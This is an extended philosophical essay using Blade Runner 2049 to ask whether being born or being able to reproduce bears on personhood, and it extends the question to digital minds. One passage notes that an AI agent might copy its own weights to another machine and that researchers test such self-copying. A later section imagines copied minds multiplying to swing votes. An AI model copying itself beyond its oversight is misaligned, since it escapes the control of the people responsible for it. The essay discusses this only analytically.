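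O'Donovan comes close to giving a being that was made a lower status. He admits that he can think of an IVF child only as, in some unclear sense, the creature of the doctors who helped conceive her, which is an uncomfortable thing to say about an actual child. Elsewhere in the book, though, he rejects the idea that anyone must pass a test of abilities to count as a person. He thinks we come to know others as persons by first being willing to treat them as persons. At the police station, only Joshi treats K this way, and only in her more relaxed moments.

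A Christian review of the film combines the same two attitudes more openly. The reviewer for Christ and Pop Culture argues that creation belongs to God, that humans may only "subcreate" (J.R.R. Tolkien's term) within the world he made, and that Wallace becomes a kind of devil by trying to take God's place. But the reviewer adds that this warning would be less effective if viewers didn't see replicants as persons, so the case against Wallace depends partly on the moral standing of the replicants he makes. The reviewer also finds an "ensouling element" in procreation, which could imply that K has no soul, but insists that giving souls is not up to us. If so, Wallace can't withhold a soul from K by making him in a factory.

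People already judge whether a child's conception was wrong separately from whether the child is a person. A man who fathers a child by rape has done something terrible, but the child is no less a person because of it.

### Persons, born or made

In "The 'Miracle' of Replicant Reproduction", a chapter in a 2019 collection on the film, the philosopher Fiona Woollard argues that whether people may treat replicants as products depends on whether replicants are persons. She argues that their not having been born doesn't settle this. Drawing on characteristics of personhood from the philosophical literature, she concludes that manufactured replicants qualify as persons, so nobody can justly own them.

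The best-known list of such characteristics comes from Warren's *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion* (1973). Warren imagines a space traveller who meets an unfamiliar race of beings and has to decide whether they are people or something he may eat. They plainly aren't human, so he needs another test of whether they are people. She suggests that he look for five traits, all of which K has.

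| Warren's trait | K |
|---|---|
| Consciousness, especially the capacity to feel pain | He bleeds, and he grieves for Joi |
| Reasoning about new and fairly complex problems | He works out that one of two matching DNA records is a copy |
| Self-motivated activity | He defies the police, Wallace and the rebels |
| Communication on indefinitely many topics | He talks about work, souls, memories and books |
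| A concept of oneself | He hopes he is the child and is crushed to learn that he isn't |

Warren doesn't require all five. She thinks the first two may well be enough, and the first three quite probably are. An owner who wants to deny that replicants are persons would do best to dispute the third, because Warren means activity that is "relatively independent of either genetic or direct external control", and Wallace sells his replicants as obedient. But even Luv, his most loyal servant, isn't fully under his control. Before she kills Joshi, she says she will lie to Wallace and tell him that Joshi tried to shoot her first.

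Another of Warren's examples closely resembles a replicant factory. Alien scientists capture the space traveller and prepare to break his body into cells, from which they will build a few hundred thousand full-grown men with his knowledge and skills. She argues that he may escape, even though these men will then never exist, because an actual person's rights outweigh those of potential people. But she takes for granted that each of the men, built in seconds, would be a "bona fide (though hardly unique) person".

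A newborn lacks most of the five traits on Warren's list. By her standard, the woman in Wallace's sack, an adult with an adult's brain, might be a person while the newborn Ana was not. In a 1982 postscript, Warren says that killing a newborn is almost never justified in a society like hers, because newborns are very close to being persons and other people would gladly raise them. Yet she accepts that on her argument it isn't strictly murder. Many readers will conclude that she has left something out, but this objection shows at most that some beings without the traits are persons too. Woollard's defense of K needs only the claim that the traits are enough to make someone a person, which can still hold if babies are persons too.

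Another worry is that people made to a template seem interchangeable. Kamm (2012), in *Cloning and Harm to Offspring*, says that even if everyone had the same genes and observable traits, we would still owe each person respect, because each would be self-conscious and able to respond to reasons, and because each "is not replaceable to himself". Wallace's duplicate of Rachael was likewise irreplaceable to herself, even though she could not replace the original for Deckard.

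### Two beings alike in mind

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, contains the most exact statement of the view that origin doesn't matter. Their principle of **ontogeny non-discrimination** says that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, and "differ only in how they came into existence". "Ontogeny" here means the way a being came about.

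An earlier, simpler version appears in Bostrom's *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001), which says that how a being came into existence does not affect its moral status. Taken literally, that is too strong. If a procedure during pregnancy caused a fetus to develop without a brain, the child's origin would have affected its status by depriving it of a mind. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss this case and point out that the child would have the same status as any other child without a brain, including one whose condition arose naturally, because the difference in status depends on the missing mind and not on what caused it.

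They also allow that origin can affect who owes what to whom. Parents have duties to their own child that they don't have to an identical child next door. Similarly, someone who creates a being with moral status may owe it more than other people do. If so, Wallace has extra responsibilities towards K because he made him, though Wallace thinks that making K entitles him to own K.

Two imaginary women, Vera and Wren, meet the principle's conditions as nearly as possible. Vera was born thirty years ago, and a company made Wren last night with all of Vera's memories, habits and abilities. This morning they have equally painful toothaches, and each can explain to a dentist why she wants the pain to stop. The dentist has as much reason to help Wren as to help Vera, and it would be strange for his decision to use an anaesthetic to depend on whether the patient was born or made.

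Their histories still matter in some ways. If Vera borrowed money from a neighbour last year, Vera owes it, although Wren seems to remember borrowing it too. Vera's husband made his vows to Vera. None of this affects whether somebody may sell Wren to a drilling company. Suppose the company loses its files and the two women get mixed up. If origin determined status, one of them would be property, but nobody could tell which by talking to them. The authorities in the films have a similar problem, as Deckard's long examination of Rachael shows.

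A defender of a kind-based account can correctly reply that the principle begs the question. If status comes from the kind a being belongs to, and kinds depend on ancestry, Vera and Wren could have the same mind but different status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky support the principle mainly by comparing its denial to the belief that moral status depends on bloodline or caste, which was once widespread but no longer is. Their opponent would have to explain why ancestry matters for Wren if it doesn't matter for the child of a low-caste family. He might say that humans are special because they typically reason and love, and that this status extends to every member of the kind, but replicants typically reason and love too.

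In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson raised a different difficulty by imagining that lightning struck a swamp and produced, by chance, an exact physical double of himself. He thought this "Swampman" would not mean anything by its words and could not recognize his friends, because it had never learned a language or met them. If he was right, a being's history partly determines what it thinks, and Wren could not have quite the same thoughts as Vera on her first morning. But Wren's memories came from Vera rather than from chance. Her tooth would hurt from the start, and within weeks she would have acquaintances and experiences of her own. K has lived and worked among people for long enough that Davidson's argument gives little reason to doubt that he has thoughts.

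### IVF babies and clones

No real case matches Vera and Wren exactly, but IVF comes close for one part of a person's origin, conception. In an essay on the film for the University of Melbourne, the philosopher Julian Savulescu recalls that before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, people worried that others would tease "test tube" babies or treat them as inferior. He says this hasn't happened and would have been wrong, because how a child is conceived has no bearing on the child's rights. IVF has since led to the birth of more than ten million children, whose classmates usually can't tell that they were conceived this way.

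This is fair evidence against O'Donovan's fear that people would come to see such children as products. It is weaker evidence against Habermas, because most IVF parents want a child but have no detailed plan for her life. We can infer little from it about manufacture as Wallace practises it, since IVF children still grow in a womb and nearly always have someone waiting to bring them up. IVF does show that deliberate human intervention at the start of a life doesn't lower anyone's status.

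Human reproductive cloning would go further, because a clone would have the same genes as an existing person. *On Replicating Persons* (Ferré, 1997) describes the fears that spread when cloning became a public issue. Some people imagined an underclass of clones, whom Ferré compares to the replicants of *Blade Runner*, at the mercy of "real people" produced in the old-fashioned way. Others expected clones to remain their makers' property, or rich people to keep them for spare organs. These fears are frightening because the clones wouldn't deserve such treatment. If clones really were property, using one for spare parts would be no worse than dismantling an old car. Savulescu calls the mistreatment of clones "clonism", by analogy with racism, and cites Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*, in which a society raises clones for their organs.

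Objections to cloning often combine a complaint about making a being with a complaint about altering it. In *Pure Cloning*, Takala and Häyry (2025) separate cloning that only reproduces an individual from cloning that also enhances or alters the result, a distinction they say earlier defences and criticisms of cloning failed to draw. An objection to the alterations does not apply to pure cloning. Wallace both makes replicants and shapes them for work. Someone who objects to the shaping is objecting to how replicants are designed, and the same objection would apply to a child whose parents bred her to work in a mine.

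Being born doesn't settle a being's status either. Savulescu discusses how researchers might grow human livers for transplant in pigs by adding human stem cells to pig embryos. Some of the human cells could end up in a pig's brain. A sow would give birth to the animal in the usual way, but that wouldn't settle whether anyone may kill it for its liver. Savulescu thinks this depends on its mental states, which would be very hard to assess in an animal that couldn't speak.

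### Gestatelings

An artificial womb would separate gestation from pregnancy, and researchers have built partial ones for animals. In 2017, a team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reported that it had kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in sealed bags of artificial amniotic fluid. The lambs' lungs were about as developed as those of a human fetus at 23 or 24 weeks. Tubes connected each lamb's umbilical vessels to a device that added oxygen to the blood, and the lamb's own heart pumped the blood through it. The lambs didn't breathe air until the researchers took them out.

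The aim is to help extremely premature babies, whose lungs may not be ready for a ventilator. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration met in September 2023 to discuss what a first human trial would require. In 2025, the published results still came from animals. No one has shown how to carry a human embryo from conception to term outside a body, so a device that could replace pregnancy altogether remains hypothetical.

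Even the partial device raises the question of what is in the bag. In 2018, the legal scholar Elizabeth Chloe Romanis proposed calling it a "gestateling". She argues that a gestateling is neither a fetus nor a newborn. It isn't a fetus because it is no longer inside a pregnant woman's body or sustained by it. It isn't a newborn because it doesn't breathe, its blood still circulates as it did in the womb, and the machine is continuing the gestation that birth would normally have ended.

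The philosopher Nick Colgrove disagreed, arguing that a gestateling has been born, since it has left its mother's body, and is therefore a newborn in an unusual kind of intensive care. Romanis replied that birth also requires a newborn's body to adapt to life outside the womb. Elselijn Kingma and Suki Finn have since distinguished the two as a change of location and a change of physiology, which ordinarily happen within minutes of each other but could be weeks apart for a gestateling.

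If birth were a criterion of personhood, someone would have to decide whether the change of location or the change of physiology counts, and either choice would be hard to defend. If location counts, a surgeon could create a person by moving a fetus from the womb to a bag of warm fluid, even though nothing about its brain or experience changed. If physiology counts, the baby becomes a person when a nurse opens the bag and the baby takes a breath. The woman in Wallace's sack would then be a person too, because she starts to breathe once she is out of it.

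Prabhpal Singh argues that a newborn has a higher moral status than a fetus because parents can have parental responsibilities towards a newborn but not yet towards a fetus. His critics object that a baby whose parents have both died has no one in that role, yet nobody thinks she matters less. Singh could reply that someone ought to take up the role, but the same might be said for the frightened, newly made replicant who falls out of a sack in the film. K, who has no parents at all, is in much the same position as the children at the orphanage.

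### Why the law starts at live birth

Warren (1989) explains in *The Moral Significance of Birth* that English common law treats live birth as the moment when a new legal person begins to exist. Courts generally class the killing of a newborn as homicide, but they have almost never classed abortion as homicide, even where it was a crime.

Warren admits that this is puzzling if status depends only on an individual's own traits, because a baby just after birth is almost the same as a fetus just before it, with the same brain and level of awareness. But she rejects the assumption that relationships never count. A newborn enters the social world, where other people can see it, hold it and look after it. She thinks this makes it right to treat the newborn as if it had a stronger right to life than it had the day before.

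Warren's second reason is that a fetus is inside a woman's body, so the law can't treat it as a person without treating her as less than one. She cites the case of Angela Carder, a pregnant woman with cancer who died in Washington in 1987, two days after a court-ordered caesarean. Carder, her family and her doctors had all opposed the operation. The baby also died, and an appeals court later set the order aside. No court could have forced Carder to undergo surgery for a child who had already been born. After birth, other people can care for the baby, so protecting it no longer requires controlling the mother's body.

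Birth is also a convenient place to draw the line because it is fairly easy to witness and date, unlike consciousness. But some societies have drawn the line later, so that being born was not enough. Warren cites the anthropologist Margaret Mead's account of the Arapesh of New Guinea, among whom a father waited within earshot of the birth and then called out "Wash it" or "Do not wash it". If the midwives washed the baby, the family raised it; otherwise, they left it to die. Many other societies used a naming or a first feeding in the same way, usually within days of the birth.

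A legal line can be useful even if there is no moral difference between the people on either side of it. Many countries let citizens vote at eighteen because the state needs some rule and can't examine everyone's judgment. Teenagers don't suddenly become wiser when they turn eighteen, and a sensible seventeen-year-old already has political interests. Similarly, starting legal personhood at birth protects babies and pregnant women well enough, but that doesn't show that anyone matters because they were born.

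The reasons for the rule also don't support excluding replicants. Protecting K doesn't require controlling a pregnant woman's body. He is already part of the social world, with a boss, neighbours who insult him and, for a while, a companion. On Warren's account, the woman in the sack enters that world as soon as Wallace and Luv can see and touch her. Like a newborn, she needs help from the people in the room, and they could give it without imposing on anyone else.

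A strict reading of the usual definitions of live birth would still exclude a child who grew from conception to term in a machine. The World Health Organization defines a live birth as the "complete expulsion or extraction from its mother" of a product of conception that then shows some sign of life, such as breathing or a heartbeat, and this child would never have been inside a mother. A gestateling would count, because doctors would have taken it from its mother with its heart beating. If a child grown entirely in a machine were ever delivered, legislators would presumably change the definition rather than let the manufacturer keep her.

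## Whether it matters that a being can have children

A company made Rachael, so she wouldn't meet any definition of live birth. She matters to the rebels because she had a child. *Reproduction in Blade Runner 2049* says the film's slave economy depends on a difference between fertile humans and supposedly sterile replicants. If so, people in 2049 decide whom they may own partly by who can reproduce, and Rachael's pregnancy is awkward for them even though she was manufactured.

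### Infertile people and fertile mice

If only those who could reproduce were persons, many people would not qualify. The World Health Organization estimated in 2023 that about one adult in six experiences infertility at some point in life. A man could lose his personhood by having a vasectomy. Children can't reproduce until puberty, so a girl would not become a person until she was about twelve. Most women reach menopause between 45 and 55 and would stop being persons then, though many live for another thirty years or more.

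A defender could relax the requirement to include anyone who was once fertile or is likely to become fertile. That would readmit most children and grandmothers, but not the roughly one woman in 5,000 who is born without a fully developed womb. She may be unable to carry a pregnancy, but that doesn't make it acceptable to buy her.

The ability to reproduce is also not enough to make a being a person. Mice can reproduce, but that doesn't make them the equals of adult humans. Mice probably do have moral status because they feel pain, but sterile mice feel pain too, so that status doesn't depend on being able to reproduce.

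Fertility can still matter a great deal to a person. Many people badly want children, and sterilizing someone by force is a terrible wrong, but the victim is still a person afterwards. If K would have liked children, his sterility is a misfortune for him, and it could hardly be one if he didn't matter for his own sake.

### From the individual to the kind

Reproduction is better evidence of personhood if having a child shows what kind of being someone is. On a kind-based account, a person is any member of a kind whose normal members can reason, even if that member cannot.

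Philosophers have a reason to consider such accounts even apart from replicants. Most people believe that infants and people with severe cognitive impairments have the same full moral status as other humans, and that most animals don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains that it is hard to find a theory that supports both beliefs. If full status depends on reasoning or self-awareness, infants don't have it. If the potential to reason is enough, infants have full status, but people whose severe impairments are permanent may not. A kind-based account gives full status to both groups.

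A rebel could use the account like this:

1. Every member of a kind whose normal members can reason is a person.
2. The normal members of humankind can reason.
3. Two beings who can have a child together belong to the same kind.
4. Rachael had a child with a human.
5. So Rachael belonged to humankind and was a person.

This argument doesn't exclude infertile women, because having a child is only one way to show that someone belongs to humankind, and having human parents is another. But it depends on a claim about biology, on Deckard being human, and on the idea that belonging to a kind can give a being its moral status.

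### What biologists mean by a species

The best-known definition of a species is the **biological species concept**, which the biologist Ernst Mayr set out in 1942. It defines a species as a group of natural populations whose members breed with one another, or could, and which is reproductively isolated from other such groups. Two populations of frogs separated by a mountain range can still belong to one species, provided they would breed if they met.

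Biologists usually count two groups as one species only if they can produce fertile offspring together. Horses and donkeys count as separate species because their offspring, mules, are nearly always sterile. A horse has 64 chromosomes and a donkey has 62, so a mule has 63, which don't pair up properly when its body makes eggs or sperm. Nobody in the film knows whether Ana can have children, so she might be a sterile hybrid of two species, like a mule. Mules are also a counterexample to Freysa's inference that a mother must be the same kind of being as her child, since a mule's mother is a horse.

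Even if Ana were fertile, she would be only one case, and Mayr's definition concerns populations that mix their genes over many generations. A few female mules have borne foals, but breeders didn't conclude that mules in general are fertile or that horses and donkeys are one species. Rachael is similar, an unexpected mother of a type that otherwise seems unable to have young. Other replicants have had many chances to conceive. Pris, one of the fugitives in the 1982 film, is a "basic pleasure model" made for military personnel, yet neither film mentions a pregnancy in any replicant of her type.

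Having fertile offspring together doesn't always settle whether two groups belong to the same species. Polar bears and brown bears sometimes have fertile cubs together, but zoologists still list them as two species. Most people with ancestors from outside Africa carry roughly 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA, so some Neanderthals and modern humans must have had children who left descendants. Specialists still disagree about whether Neanderthals were a separate species.

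The definition of a species as a group that can interbreed doesn't apply to organisms that reproduce without mating. Bdelloid rotifers are microscopic freshwater animals that lay unfertilized eggs, and nobody has confirmed finding a male. Biologists sort them into hundreds of species by their anatomy and genes. They would probably have to classify factory-made replicants the same way, since almost none of them has parents or offspring. Going by anatomy alone, they would put Rachael with humans, as Coco does until K spots the serial number.

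### What follows if Deckard is human, and if he isn't

If Deckard is human, his and Rachael's child, Ana, is good evidence that Rachael was biologically very close to humans. An embryo needs two sets of genes that work together, and Ana has lived to adulthood, though possibly with a weak immune system. If Ana had healthy children of her own, the evidence that humans and Rachael's model were one species would be much stronger.

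K is harder to classify. Biologists can usually classify a sterile animal by its parents. A worker honeybee seldom reproduces, but she belongs to the same species as the queen because the queen is her mother. K has no mother, so the rebels would have to say that he belongs with Rachael because he resembles her in anatomy and DNA. As far as anyone can tell, he resembles ordinary humans about as closely. If resemblance is enough to make him the same kind of being as Rachael, it also makes him the same kind as Joshi, and the rebels could have argued that without a pregnancy.

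Joshi might reply that Rachael was human after all but that sterile replicants are not. This would keep her wall but move it to run between Rachael and K. But she would then have to explain why infertility makes K something other than human when an infertile policeman is still human.

If Deckard is a replicant, the child shows that two replicants could breed with each other, but not whether a replicant and a human could. Replicants might then be a separate species, if enough of them could reproduce as Rachael and Deckard did. But being a species isn't enough to make them persons, since mice are also a species. For replicants to be persons on a kind-based account, normal replicants must also be able to reason. They can, and people who worked with them could easily have noticed this long before Ana was born.

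The birth would help most against someone who denied that replicants are a kind of being, on the grounds that a product line isn't one, any more than a make of car is. If replicants bred for many generations, they would have a line of descent that didn't depend on a manufacturer. But one daughter is a very small start, and K would be neither her ancestor nor her descendant.

Pötter describes the child as a replicant born from another replicant, and takes K to imply that she has inherited "some special humanlike feature" by being born. If both her parents were replicants, at least one of them must have had the feature for her to inherit it. A manufactured being could then have the feature and pass it on, which makes it hard to argue that only people who were born can have it.

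### The charge of speciesism

Biology could show at most that replicants are human, not that being human makes someone a person. The philosopher Peter Singer (1974) argued in *All Animals Are Equal* that species has no moral importance in itself. Racists give more weight to the interests of their own race, and he thinks most people make the same mistake with their own species, which he calls **speciesism**. The charge bears directly on Ana's birth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* explains that, on this view, sharing a human genetic make-up and emerging from a human pregnancy matter no more morally than being born in Malaysia or Canada.

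People often explain humans' moral status by naming something special about them, such as reason or language. Ross (2020) sets out the objection that some animals will have the property or some humans will lack it. A kind-based account tries to avoid this objection by looking at what is normal for the species, but Singer can ask why an individual's status should depend on what others of its species can do.

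One objection to Singer is that his view seems to give a firefighter as much reason to save a rabbit as to save a person. He can reply that death is very bad for an ordinary adult human but not for most animals, so the firefighter may save the person first without thinking that the person's interests count for more than the rabbit's equal interests. By the same reasoning, death would be very bad for K, who has hopes and unfinished business to lose. On Singer's view, K's sterility matters only if he minds it, and his pain counts as much as the same pain in Joshi.

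Bernard Williams defended a concern for humans as such in his essay "The Human Prejudice", and Grau (2016) explains and defends his argument in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Williams starts from the thought that there is no cosmic point of view from which anyone is important. Humans matter more to us, and we don't need a cosmic reason for this. Philosophers who base moral concern on rationality or self-awareness instead of humanity have to explain why those properties matter. If they matter because we value them, then being human can matter for the same reason. Williams suspects that anyone who says the world is simply better for containing rational beings is still assuming a cosmic point of view.

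Williams then imagines aliens, wiser than us, who decide to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our culture. People who resisted would be acting from loyalty to their species, much as a cultural group might resist being absorbed by a stronger one. Williams concludes that we already have an ethical idea of species loyalty, although he knew that loyalty to a group often comes with lies and violence.

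Julian Savulescu objects that being human is "merely having the property of being able to interbreed" or having certain chromosomes, and that neither is morally significant. If he is right about what Williams means, loyalty to one's species is loyalty to whoever could have children with one's relatives, which would be an odd basis for ethics. Grau replies that Williams means the everyday idea of a human being, which people had long before they knew about genetics. Savulescu imagines us discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon, and thinks we wouldn't much care. Grau agrees, but thinks this is because we would still regard them as human in the everyday sense.

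This reply makes interbreeding irrelevant to Williams's argument. It should also help K, since someone made of flesh and blood ought to be an easier case than someone made of silicon. But the everyday idea of a human being in 2049 excludes replicants, and Joshi could describe her wall between humans and replicants as loyalty to her species. Williams has an answer to her, because he thinks concern for humans differs from racism partly in that oppressed human groups eventually speak for themselves, whereas other animals never will. Freysa speaks for herself, so in this respect prejudice against replicants is closer to racism than to our preference for humans over animals.

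### Genes for moral agency and persons who might have been

Liao (2008), in *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, tries to show, without favouring the human species, that all human beings can have rights. He argues that the genetic basis for moral agency, roughly the ability to act on moral reasons, is enough for having rights. The relevant genes must be active and working together in the organism. Someone who has them has rights even if an injury prevents her from ever acting morally, and whatever the other members of her species are like.

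Grau (2010), in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao’s Genetic Account*, objects to Liao's account with the case of Betsy, a conscious child whose genetic disorder has left her permanently incapable of moral agency. Her doctors first say that the damaged gene isn't part of the genetic basis for moral agency. Months later, they admit that they mixed up her results with another child's and that she lacks one of the relevant genes. Betsy hasn't changed, but her parents now have to wonder whether she has any rights. Liao could reply that his account gives only one way of having rights and that Betsy may have them on other grounds. Grau thinks Liao would then have to explain those grounds without making the genes redundant.

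Liao allows that even a machine could have rights if it had something that worked like the genetic basis for moral agency. K decides for moral reasons to save Deckard, so he must have whatever physical basis such decisions require, whether or not he could father a child. If Deckard is human, Ana is some evidence that Rachael had the relevant genes too, because her genes combined with a human's to produce a moral agent. But the first film gives more direct evidence of Rachael's moral agency when she shoots a replicant who is about to kill Deckard.

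Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, doubts that most people are speciesists. In a lecture reported on the blog Practical Ethics, he argued that nobody thinks Superman matters less for belonging to another species. Kagan concludes that we give special weight to persons, meaning beings who are self-conscious and at least minimally rational, a definition that both Superman and K meet.

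Kagan still has to explain why many people give a human with a severe cognitive impairment a higher status than an animal with similar abilities. He suggests that such a human is a **modal person**, someone who isn't a person and can't become one but could have been one if her early development had gone differently. He isn't confident that this view, modal personism, can be adequately defended. He also considers the simpler idea that a being's interests count more if typical adults of its species are persons. In his reply, *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer says that natural law ethicists commonly defend this view, that others have often criticized it, and that it isn't speciesism.

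DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, compares a modal person, someone who isn't a person but could have been, to a kick in American football that narrowly misses. The kicker could have scored, but his team gets no points for that. Kagan replies in part that how much regret it is rational to feel over a missed good may depend on how remote the possibility was, so possibilities can matter. DeGrazia accepts this about regret, but it doesn't follow that the missed kick deserves any points, or that being a modal person gives someone a higher moral status.

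K doesn't need Kagan's extra category of "modal person", but some replicants might. Suppose a fault in the plastic sack starves a replicant's brain of oxygen, and she never becomes self-conscious. She would have the higher status of a modal person because she could have been a person. Suppose instead that Wallace takes Luv's sales advice about not wasting money on intelligence to an extreme, and designs a worker whose genes rule out self-consciousness from the start. Kagan is inclined to think that a being whose essential genes prevented it from ever being a person has no higher status than an animal with similar abilities. Wallace could then give his workers a lower status by deliberately designing them without self-consciousness than by carelessly damaging their brains, which seems backwards.

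McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, adds that if scientists learned to enhance a dog's brain gradually, the dog could become a person too. The category would then include some dogs and would no longer set humans apart. Many of these dogs could presumably have puppies, as dogs can now, so their fertility would have nothing to do with the change in their status.

### What the child could be evidence of

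Singer, Williams, Liao and Kagan disagree about much, but none of them gives Joshi a good reason to exclude K for being sterile. Someone who still thinks that status comes from belonging to humankind could take Ana's birth as evidence that Rachael, at least, was built with much the same biology as a human, especially if Deckard is human.

The birth also weakens the case for treating replicants' sterility as a sign that they are a fundamentally different sort of being. Rachael was a replicant and she conceived, so being a replicant doesn't by itself rule out having children. K's sterility may be due to something as small as a missing hormone or a badly formed duct, as it often is in human men, and doctors don't take such conditions as evidence that a patient isn't human.

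## What a reproductive test would mean for artificial minds

A doctor could look for the cause of K's sterility, but Joi, his holographic companion, is a program and has no organs to examine. If she has a mind, it is the only one in *Blade Runner 2049* without a body.

### A mind without a body

At first Joi can appear only in K's apartment, under a ceiling projector. Bright Lights Film Journal compares this to solitary confinement and notes that she complains of cabin fever. K then buys a portable projector so she can go outdoors. When the police are about to come after him, she asks him to delete her from the console at home, where they could search her memories. He warns her that if anything happens to the portable device, she will be gone. She answers, "Yes, like a real girl." Luv later crushes the device under her boot.

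K could buy another Joi with the same face and manner, but she wouldn't remember him. Den of Geek's *Blade Runner 2049 and the Role of Joi in a Joyless World* describes Joi as a product who changes her clothes on a whim and lets K pretend his bowl of mush is a steak dinner. Christianity Today's *Blade Runner 2049 Finds Hope Within Its Bleak Dystopia* finds her declaration of love hollow because, without a body, "there is something less-than-human about Joi".

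Nobody in the film claims that Joi, K's holographic companion, has any moral or legal standing. Mariette, a replicant who works with the underground, tells her that there is less inside her than she thinks. When Freysa, the underground's leader, says "we", she means replicants. K mourns Joi but never suggests that destroying her was a crime. They may all be right about her, since a company that sells affection has good reason to make a program sound loving whether or not it feels anything. But nobody tries to find out whether Joi feels anything, and asking whether she was born or can have children wouldn't help them.

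Suppose Wallace's engineers achieved more than they intended, and Joi really is afraid when Luv raises her boot. She still wouldn't count as a person if the criterion were birth, because nobody gestated or delivered her, or if it were fertility, because she can't bear a child. Nothing anyone learned about her fear or her thoughts could change either result. Unlike Joi, K could still be counted as a person if someone treated his arrival from the sack as a birth, or used a kind-based account to place him among humans because of his anatomy.

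The tests are no more useful as evidence about Joi, since no program can become pregnant, whether or not it feels anything. Ancestry can still be evidence of feeling in another way. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, an article on the moral status of robots, compares a dog with a robot dog. We can infer that the real dog feels pain because it shares an evolutionary history with us and has a similar brain. The robot has no nerves, so its yelp is weaker evidence. On this view, what a being is made of matters as evidence of whether it can feel. This is a fair reason to be more doubtful about Joi than about K, who has a human-like brain, although that brain was manufactured.

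The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination implies that if two beings are known to have the same mind, their ancestry makes no difference to their moral status. In *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?*, Douglas, Powell and Savulescu (2013) similarly argue that an organism's genealogy doesn't affect its moral status. They discuss much simpler life, a bacterium whose genome researchers had assembled from chemicals in 2010.

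### Whether copying is reproduction

A computer could copy Joi in moments. She would pass the fertility test if reproduction requires nothing more than copying.

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine like itself. If it works from a plan, the plan apparently has to include a picture of the plan, which includes another picture, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this regress by having the machine use its plan in two ways. His automaton has four parts:

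1. A constructor builds whatever a description specifies.
2. A copier duplicates a description without acting on it.
3. A controller runs the constructor and the copier, then puts the new description into the new machine.
4. A description specifies the first three parts.

The copier treats the description as a string of symbols, so the description doesn't have to describe itself. The new machine has all four parts and can repeat the process. If the copier makes a mistake, later machines can inherit it, much as living things inherit mutations. Cells also use DNA in both ways, following it to build proteins and copying it when they divide, although von Neumann worked out his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

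A set of model weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, resembles only the description. Weights stored on a disk don't build or copy anything. An AI agent, which is a model connected to software that lets it act on a computer, comes closer because it might send its own weights to another machine and start them running there. Developers and researchers now test whether AI systems can copy themselves without human help.

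An agent that did this might not meet von Neumann's standard. He assumed that his automaton would find the parts it needed lying around. If a working computer counts as one of those parts, the agent has reproduced. If the computer is more like the agent's body, the agent would have to build a computer too.

The philosopher of biology James Griesemer sets a stricter requirement, which he calls material overlap. On his account, a parent passes some of its own matter to its offspring, along with the ability to develop. When a bacterium divides, each new cell contains part of the old one, and Ana began as a cell from Rachael's body. A photocopy fails the requirement because it contains no paper from the original. A copied model also fails, since the second computer receives only a signal and stores the same numbers in its own circuits.

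Retroviruses such as HIV are hard to reconcile with this requirement. The virus carries its genes as RNA. An infected cell acquires a DNA version of them and uses it to make new viruses, which needn't contain any matter from the original. Yet it would be odd to deny that HIV reproduces. Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher of biology, handles such cases by recognizing "scaffolded" reproducers, which rely on machinery outside themselves to multiply. A virus relies on a cell's machinery, unlike a bacterium, which has its own.

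Joi fits Godfrey-Smith's description fairly well, because Wallace's computers copy her much as a cell copies a virus, without needing her consent. But if being copied this way is enough to pass the fertility test, a spreadsheet passes too. If it isn't enough, every artificial mind fails, including any that can think and suffer as K does. Either way, the test doesn't distinguish programs that have minds from those that don't.

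A copy also differs from a child. Ana's life was her own from the start, whereas an exact copy of K's Joi would begin with all her memories and her attachment to K. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which computers run a scanned human mind, Alice, many times in isolation, with exactly the same experiences each time. Kent asks whether a thousand such lives would be worth about a thousand times as much as one, or only about the same. He points out that making a thousand copies of Alice would probably be easier than scanning a thousand different people.

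Copying a mind raises the question of whether the copy counts as a second life, which nobody asks about a couple's second child. Kent suggests that science might one day affect the answer, as it did with fatherhood. Before genetics, people could reasonably have thought that a child's father was the man who acted as the father and whom others accepted in that role. The discovery of DNA added another fact that many came to think important. A theory of consciousness might similarly reveal something about whether a copy is the same person as the original.

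### One voter, a thousand copies

In the film, people use replicants' supposed sterility to keep them below humans. Digital minds would have the opposite problem, because being easy to copy would make it harder to give them equal rights. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss this in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). Most democracies give every adult one vote and let people have as many children as they like. The two rules can coexist because children take years to grow up and then often disagree with their parents. A digital mind might make a thousand adult copies of itself within hours, all with its opinions and each entitled to a vote under the first rule.

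A town of 10,000 voters, one of them digital, might vote by 5,300 to 4,700 to keep its library open, with the digital voter on the losing side. If that voter made 1,000 copies of itself before the next vote and nobody else changed sides, the town would vote by 5,700 to 5,300 to close the library. The original voter and its copies would cast 1,001 of the 11,000 votes, about 9 per cent, and 601 copies would have been enough to win. If the original and each copy could make another copy every hour, there would be 16,384 of them after fourteen hours, more than everyone else in the town.

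This could happen even if the digital voter had no ambition. A company that owned the program could copy whichever version voted the way the company wanted. Wallace could try the same thing with obedient replicants if they ever got the vote, and so could whoever controlled the birthing centre in *Blade Runner 2099*, though both would be slower than copying a program.

One remedy, making all the copies share a single vote, is unfair to copies that go on to live separate lives. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, illustrates this with a "fission-fusion monster" that splits into a thousand copies on Tuesday and merges again on Wednesday. On Thursday it splits again, and this time 200 of the copies go on to live separately for good. If each copy gets a full vote, the monster can split just before an election to gain votes. If they share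 one vote, each of the 200 has only a thousandth of a vote, however different its life becomes. A copy could get a larger share by merging again, but that might be a kind of death.

A government could instead limit copying. This would preserve one vote for each mind, but it would let the government control who may reproduce, and people rightly object when governments do this to humans. The government could also make copies wait eighteen years to vote. The copies would have time to form their own opinions, but the original voter's side might still gain hundreds of votes.

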